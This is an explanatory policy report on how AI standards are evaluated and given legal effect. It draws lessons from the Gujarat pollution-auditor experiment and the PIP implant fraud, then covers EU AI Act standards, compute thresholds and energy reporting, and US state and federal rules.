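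This could help explain why other studies disagree, since their samples may contain different shares of conscientious and superficial adopters. Selection still complicates the result, because facilities that implement a standard thoroughly may have been well managed already. Customers cannot tell conscientious adopters from superficial ones by their certificates.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how auditors worked and then checked their reports. Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its air and water pollution. The state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

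Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the cost of a full set of measurements, which was about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took this as a sign that auditors often skipped the measurements.

The regulator approved the experiment and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

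- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

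Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
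| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

When Duflo and colleagues measured emissions again about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

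The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limits. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

Random assignment largely removes selection bias, but the experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

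### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can also miss a fraud because they never look at the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland audited and approved PIP's quality system under European law. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

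During those ten years TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. If it had compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with its sales of implants, it might have noticed that PIP had not bought enough gel to fill them all. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make such checks or to arrive unannounced, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical-device manufacturers.

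One fraud is little evidence of how often certification fails. But a similar fraud could get past an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which does not test the product either. A developer could show the auditors a careful procedure for choosing training data, then train the model on different data.

### What might carry over to AI

Auditors who certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, but it may do less damage in AI certification. Gujarat's auditors often charged less than an honest audit would have cost, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 regulates audit time and accreditation bodies observe some audits. The rate of false reports in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to the rate in AI certification, which nobody appears to have measured.

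Backchecks work only where two people can measure the same thing in the same way. At a chimney, a second team can use the same instruments and expect a similar reading. In AI, a second team could run the referral tool from the earlier example on the same 500 letters and count the urgent ones it missed, or check whether engineers had investigated a particular alert. But if two auditors disagree about whether a firm gave enough thought to its effects on society, neither has necessarily lied. Many AI harms have no agreed measure, and the weaker results for water pollution suggest that firms may neglect what outsiders find hard to see.

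Training compute is one of the easier quantities to backcheck. A regulator might be suspicious if many developers reported totals between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but a developer can legally plan a run to stay below the threshold. Plants in Gujarat could likewise have been aiming just below the limit, and the researchers ruled this out only because the backcheck readings did not cluster just below it.

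To change behaviour, accurate audits also need consequences. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, while a firm that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may lose only its certificate. Too few companies train the most capable models to provide a useful sample for repeating the experiment. An experiment would be more practical among the many firms that sell or use ordinary AI tools.

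### How to test an AI standard

Lane proposes evaluating AI standards with a theory of change, a written account of how an intervention is supposed to reach its goal. Inputs, such as experts' time, and activities, such as drafting, produce an output, the published standard. The standard is then meant to lead to outcomes, chiefly that organisations adopt it, and finally to the goal, such as fewer harmful errors. Setting out these steps helps an evaluator find where a standard fails. If firms buy ISO/IEC 42001 but test their products no better than before, the problem lies between the output and the outcomes.

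The evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose some suppliers of referral tools adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and the share of urgent letters their tools miss falls from 4% to 2% in a year. If the share falls from 4.5% to 3.5% at suppliers that did not adopt it, perhaps because everyone now has a better language model, the standard accounts for at most one of the two percentage points. This method, called difference in differences, allows for the groups' different starting levels. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which would be wrong if the adopters had already planned to spend more on testing.

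Such a study would need error rates from before adoption, measured the same way in both groups, and the date and scope of each certificate. It would also need a record of other changes, such as new models or laws. Lane suggests estimating adoption from sales, downloads, citations and surveys, but a firm can download a standard without practising it, so the evaluator would have to inspect a sample of firms.

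Counting reported incidents would not be enough either. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for reporting concerns and harm, so a firm that adopts it may record more incidents even as its products improve. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat reported more pollution at plants under the new system, although those plants were emitting less. For the referral tools, hospital doctors could instead re-read a random sample of letters from every supplier.

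A large customer could make the comparison much more reliable by introducing the standard in stages. If a health service planned to require certificates from 200 suppliers, it could choose 100 at random to start a year early, so that suppliers didn't select their own group, and compare the two groups before the rest joined.

Lane's report is a proposal for discussion, and nobody has yet applied its approach to AI standards. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Lane said that standards which meet a practical need are more likely to be adopted. Lane goes further in the report, writing that standards developed by consensus with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, a claim the method ought to test. Elsewhere Lane is more cautious, recommending a feasibility study first and accepting that nobody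 will be able to isolate the effect of some standards, because too few organisations adopt them or too much else changes at the same time.

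## How does European law use AI standards and compute figures?

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. For general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, it uses training compute to identify the models whose developers have the heaviest duties. The standards the European Commission has requested for the Act cover only high-risk systems, so model developers have a Code of Practice instead.

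### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Under EU product law, legislators have set essential requirements since 1985, and European standards bodies have worked out how manufacturers can meet them. A standard that these bodies write for this purpose at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard.

In a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how standards for the AI Act are written. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. It sent the original request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was final, and a revised one in 2025. Experts in CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. Seven Commission officials observe the work and can explain the law, but they cannot vote or write the text.

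Once CEN and CENELEC have approved a standard, the Commission's staff check that it agrees with the law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and contains tests that other people can repeat. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. It can refuse to publish the reference, but it cannot rewrite the standard's technical content. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

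Publication gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a national authority questions whether the tool is accurate enough. If the firm followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, the authority has to assume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers, unless it finds evidence to the contrary. The standard is voluntary, so the firm can use its own method instead, but it then has to show from scratch that the method satisfies the Act, which means more work and more legal risk.

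For some products, applying standards also affects who can assess conformity. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity. A provider of a facial recognition system can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, must assess the system.

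### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control the quality of what it makes. JTC 21's draft came out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and reports that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was nearly three and a half years after the first request.

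EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it especially to Article 17 of the Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system and lists thirteen things it must include. The standard turns that list into requirements that companies can implement and auditors can check.

The firm with the hiring tool would need a written strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will assess the tool and handle later changes. It would also need procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing its data and monitoring it after sale, and a record of who is accountable for each. Article 17 also requires the firm to set up a procedure in advance for reporting serious incidents. For example, a customer might report that the tool has been ranking women below equally qualified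 men. If that breaches equality law, it may count as a serious incident, which the firm generally has to report to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, a firm can follow all these procedures and still sell an unfair tool. For example, it could train the tool on unrepresentative data, which would break Article 10 of the Act.

A harmonised standard normally has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to provisions of the law. The presumption of conformity covers only the provisions listed there. One compliance vendor's summary of EN 18286 lists only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to write technical documentation before it sells a system and to keep it up to date. If that is right, the standard's clauses on subjects such as risk management and human oversight help a firm organise its work but give it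 no presumption of conformity with the articles on those subjects.

Even the presumption for Article 17 is legally uncertain. In the 2024 text of the Act, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* reproduces, the presumption covers the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems and the duties on general-purpose models, but Article 17 is in Section 3. A firm that wants to rely on EN 18286 in a dispute should therefore check the current text of Article 40 and the wording of the Commission's decision. In practice, an authority would probably find it hard to penalise a firm for a quality system that followed a standard the Commission had reviewed and cited.

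### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management, was unsuitable for Article 17, although adopting it could have saved JTC 21 time. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and Article 17 in what risk means and what the management system is for.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation judges against objectives it sets itself. These can include protecting the public, but also profit or reputation. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it requires providers to consider harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

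Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to assess the effect on applicants but lets it set its own limit for an acceptable gap. The Act requires the firm to eliminate or reduce the risk as far as technically feasible, whatever its own objectives are. The Act does not set a maximum gap either, so the firm and the authority could still disagree about what is acceptable, but the firm could not defend the gap by arguing that closing it would reduce sales.

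ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 also cover different tasks. BSI (2026) compared them for a webinar and found nothing in the standard on reporting serious incidents to authorities, communicating with notified bodies, or planning for conformity assessment. The standard has controls on data, but organisations can exclude them. BSI sells standards and audits, so it gains from a market for a second standard, but these gaps are easy to confirm from the texts.

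BSI says EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than replacing it. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse its internal audits, management reviews and document controls. The European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, may cause confusion because its "EN" prefix shows only that CEN and CENELEC have adopted the text. A European standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only after it is cited in the *Official Journal*.

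### The other standards and the new deadlines

The European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, some of which JTC 21 has combined. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Part of the AI Act | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and governance | Article 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
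| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 |

When CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286, they said standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come as part of a wider set. These are harder to write because they concern the AI system itself. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the detail of their technical requirements, how they fitted together, and what each one covered.

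The delays led the EU to change the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start date depend on whether standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. The final amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

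The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect, six days before the original deadline. The recitals of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the late standards as one reason the compliance burden was "heavier than expected".

Because the dates are fixed, companies know when the duties begin, but the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the start of public comment to citation. At that pace, another draft would have to go out for comment by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the first deadline. Companies would also need time to apply the standard.

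As a fallback, *Article 41* of the AI Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, which would be quicker to produce but would not give companies that presumption.

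### Compute thresholds for general-purpose models

Lawmakers took a different approach to general-purpose models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as having systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as helping people make chemical weapons.

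Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and other attacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

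The Commission's guidelines add two lower figures, so European law now gives compute four roles:

| Training compute | Source | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Guidelines | The model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Article 51 | The law presumes that the model has systemic risk |
| More than a third of the original model's compute, used to modify it | Guidelines | The company that modified the model becomes a provider |
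| Any amount, for a general-purpose model | Annex XI | The provider documents the figure |

Training compute above 10²³ FLOP is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The Commission would not regard a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as general-purpose if it could only transcribe speech, because its abilities would be too narrow. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only its own changes, such as the data and compute it added.

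A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. If the developer in the earlier examples, whose model took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, approves a further stage of training that will bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, it cannot wait for that stage to finish before notifying the Commission. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the criterion, so the compute count becomes legal evidence. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

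The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the higher-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the Act include the model's test results, the quality of its training data, and its number of users. This power matters more as developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about.

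If the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can change it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The 10²³ figure and the one-third rule are easier to change because they appear only in the guidelines.

### The Code of Practice

A developer whose model has systemic risk must "assess and mitigate" that risk, but the AI Act largely leaves open how to do so. A harmonised standard could eventually provide the details. Until then, developers can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance.

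Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert also reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 1 August, a day before the duties on general-purpose models began.

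Developers that sign the Code get a recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption of conformity. Developers that do not sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission could give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law.

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter resembles a management standard. It requires a developer to divide responsibility for systemic risk, provide the necessary staff, money, information and computing resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At a large developer, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of research might own it, a separate risk team might support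 and monitor the work, and internal auditors might provide assurance.

That report includes a detailed checklist for dividing the responsibilities. An outsider could use it to check whether a developer had filled each role, but not whether the people in those roles made good decisions.

### Documenting compute and energy

Annex XI of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the computing resources used in training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give these figures to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request, but do not have to publish them. Open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

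*Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that does not know the energy consumption can base the figure on information about computing resources. For the model that took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the provider could divide that total by the speed its chips achieved, which was 34% of their full speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This gives about 7.4 million chip-hours, or 7.4 GWh at one kilowatt per chip. A provider that assumed the chips ran at full speed would get only 2.5 GWh.

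The Act does not say which assumption to use. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* lists the lack of a standard reporting method and the omission of energy used at inference among the Act's main weaknesses. It recommends measuring the servers' cumulative energy use, which would make the estimate above unnecessary. An earlier paper, *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), traces such gaps to the negotiations over the Act, which weakened the environmental provisions the European Parliament had supported in June 2023.

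The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission already has the power to set a binding method for counting training compute. Under Article 53(5), it can adopt delegated acts with methods for measuring and calculating both compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It can do this without waiting for a standards committee.

The European Commission has ordered a study that could lead to a measurement framework and an energy and emissions label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers development, training and use, and that the Commission considers data on computing resources, electricity and hardware necessary for a full picture. Article 40 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to request standards documents on saving energy and other resources.

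The Code of Practice's documentation form lets a provider omit the figure for training energy if a supplier of hardware or computing services has not given it critical information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the Ombudsman that this exemption breaks the Act and makes the energy duty unenforceable. The Act allows an estimate when the true figure is unknown, and a provider that has counted its FLOP can nearly always make a rough one. The exemption is easier to defend for a provider that rents its chips and cannot find out how much power they used, but even that provider could give a range.

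The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only judge the Code as a whole. The European Ombudsman announced an inquiry into that position and the energy exemption (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

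### Private bodies writing rules with legal effect

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their working documents are confidential. Technical committees have worked this way for decades, but critics say the AI standards involve political choices as well as technical ones.

For example, engineers can calculate different measures of bias, but choosing one for a standard means deciding what fairness requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors for either group, but selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It would pass a standard that compared error rates but could fail one that compared selection rates.

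In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had requested free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

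The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of the law only when the *Official Journal* cites it. On that view, the public has been entitled to request EN 18286 since October 2026, but not the unfinished drafts, minutes or experts' comments. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the draft of EN 18286 in German and English from €149.80. That price is minor for most companies, but it may deter a job applicant or a small charity that wants to comment.

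Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It said a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and asked the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations. It also wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

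That figure is hard to verify because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's membership list does not show who employs each expert. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with clients in the industry. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft text between meetings, while a charity's expert may have a few hours a month.

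The EU tries to balance this by funding groups that represent other interests. For standards work on all subjects, the consumer group ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. Some of these groups have real influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning. ECOS appears to follow the AI work but take little part in technical discussions, which may matter if the committee takes up energy reporting.

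The Commission defends a central role for industry because companies have the necessary expertise and will use the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards work, since they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings outside the official minutes. The Commission's argument against barring AI providers' employees is strong, but it does not justify keeping their employers' names secret.

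In April, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked to meet Commission staff to find out whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more transparent. Anjinho's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful, but encouraged it to use its existing means to make their procedures more open and added a series of suggestions. The announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), emphasized that request, which the Commission is free to decline.

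A change in the law could have more effect. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, easier access to standards, and a new procedure for requesting technical work through common specifications. The proposal would also speed up the drafting of standards and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Speed and inclusiveness can conflict, because small firms and charities need time to read and comment on drafts. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and JTC 21 will probably need to finish most of its work for the AI Act under the existing rules.

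## How does American law use AI standards and compute figures?

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so American rules come from the states, from agencies such as bank supervisors, and from voluntary agreements with the White House. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers have duties. The federal government also had a compute threshold for about fifteen months. Texas protects some firms that follow a recognised risk framework. Colorado passed a similar rule in 2024 but has since replaced it.

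### The federal reporting rule that ended

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, models capable enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The order's text appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

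Each company was to report its training plans, who owned the model's parameters, and how it protected them against theft. It was also to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. NIST was to write the guidance for those tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster was to report its location and total computing power.

The order left the technical definitions to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to consult other departments and update the definitions regularly. Until then, temporary figures applied:

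| What triggered a report | Figure | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | 11 times the 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP model in the earlier examples |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | 10 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens |
| Having a cluster in one data centre, with fast networking | 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak | 101,000 NVIDIA H100 chips |

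The figure for biology was a thousand times lower because a fairly small model trained on DNA or proteins might help someone design a dangerous virus. The cluster figure would let the government find out about a site before anyone trained a large model there. A cluster of that speed would take about 34 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation.

The order counted both whole-number and floating-point operations but gave no method for adding them up. It also didn't specify a number format for measuring a cluster's speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so about 51,000 chips would have been enough to reach the speed threshold using the 8-bit figure.

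In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. Every quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the limit, that they had or planned to have within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions. The proposal excluded sparsity, a technique that can double a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros, from the cluster calculation, but it gave no formula for counting a training run's operations. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to report.

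The rule never took effect. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, 20 January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026). Ansari argues that the order still showed governments can run a reporting system based on compute, though nobody tested how accurate the reports were. Without a permanent rule, there was little experience to judge by.

The administration has since asked for access to models instead of reports on compute. On 5 May 2026 it announced that NIST's centre for AI testing had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine models before release, according to EY. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary federal framework for such access. An earlier draft would have asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, but the signed version reduced this to 30 days (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Part of the review is classified.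 Testing can reveal things about a model that compute figures can't, but the government needs the developer's agreement to do it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer used 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 8 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

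That definition is less detailed than the European Commission's guidelines. Suppose a developer trains a model whose design requires 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations, but its chips carry out 1.2 × 10²⁶ because they recompute intermediate results. The Commission says developers need not count the repeated work. SB 53 has no rule on recomputation, synthetic data or the forward passes of a teacher model.

California's law is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. The compute total includes compute used for changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a small firm that briefly fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model has trained a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the firm's total. The Commission's one-third rule avoids this result, but California has no equivalent.

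The consequences for the small firm would be limited, because most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill in this way and gave smaller developers a less demanding transparency report. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators also wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

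SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this includes the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, or evades its developer's control. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

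This is a duty to explain, and the developer still chooses which standards to use, if any. It could write that it follows the AI RMF for incidents, has no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and counts compute by the Frontier Model Forum's principles. But it must then follow its published framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A company that says it follows a voluntary standard can therefore be legally held to it.

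SB 53 uses a developer's compute figure to decide whether the law applies, but does not require the developer to publish it. A developer that accepts that it is covered does not have to say whether it used 2 × 10²⁶ operations or 10²⁷. A dispute would be most likely with a developer that said it was just below the threshold. The Attorney General would then have to obtain the training records and argue about how to count the operations, which the law does not specify.

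Only California's legislature can change the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. No international standard for counting compute appears to exist, so the department will have little to consult on that point.

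California can also give a federal document legal effect. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter, and developers can then meet the state's reporting requirement by following that document. NIST's guidance on incidents might qualify if NIST added deadlines and a severity scale.

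### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and had computing costs above $100 million. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule would have covered some distilled models that needed far less compute than the originals.

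Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it, and the legislature did so in early 2026. The amended law largely follows California's. Its compute threshold is 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. As in California, these developers must publish a framework that covers their use of standards. A developer subject to both laws can probably use the same compute calculation for each.

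The laws differ more in how they are enforced. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules, which might eventually clarify how to count compute, but it appears that changing the compute figure is up to the legislature.

### Following a framework as a defence

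Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The Act had no compute threshold. It required organisations that used AI for such decisions to run a risk-management programme, and named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as references for judging whether the programme was reasonable.

It also offered an affirmative defence, which is a set of facts that a defendant can prove to escape liability even if the accusation is true. Take the hiring tool from the section on European law, which wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. If the Attorney General sued, the firm would have had to prove that it:

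- discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review;
- cured the violation; and
- otherwise complied with a recognised framework, such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

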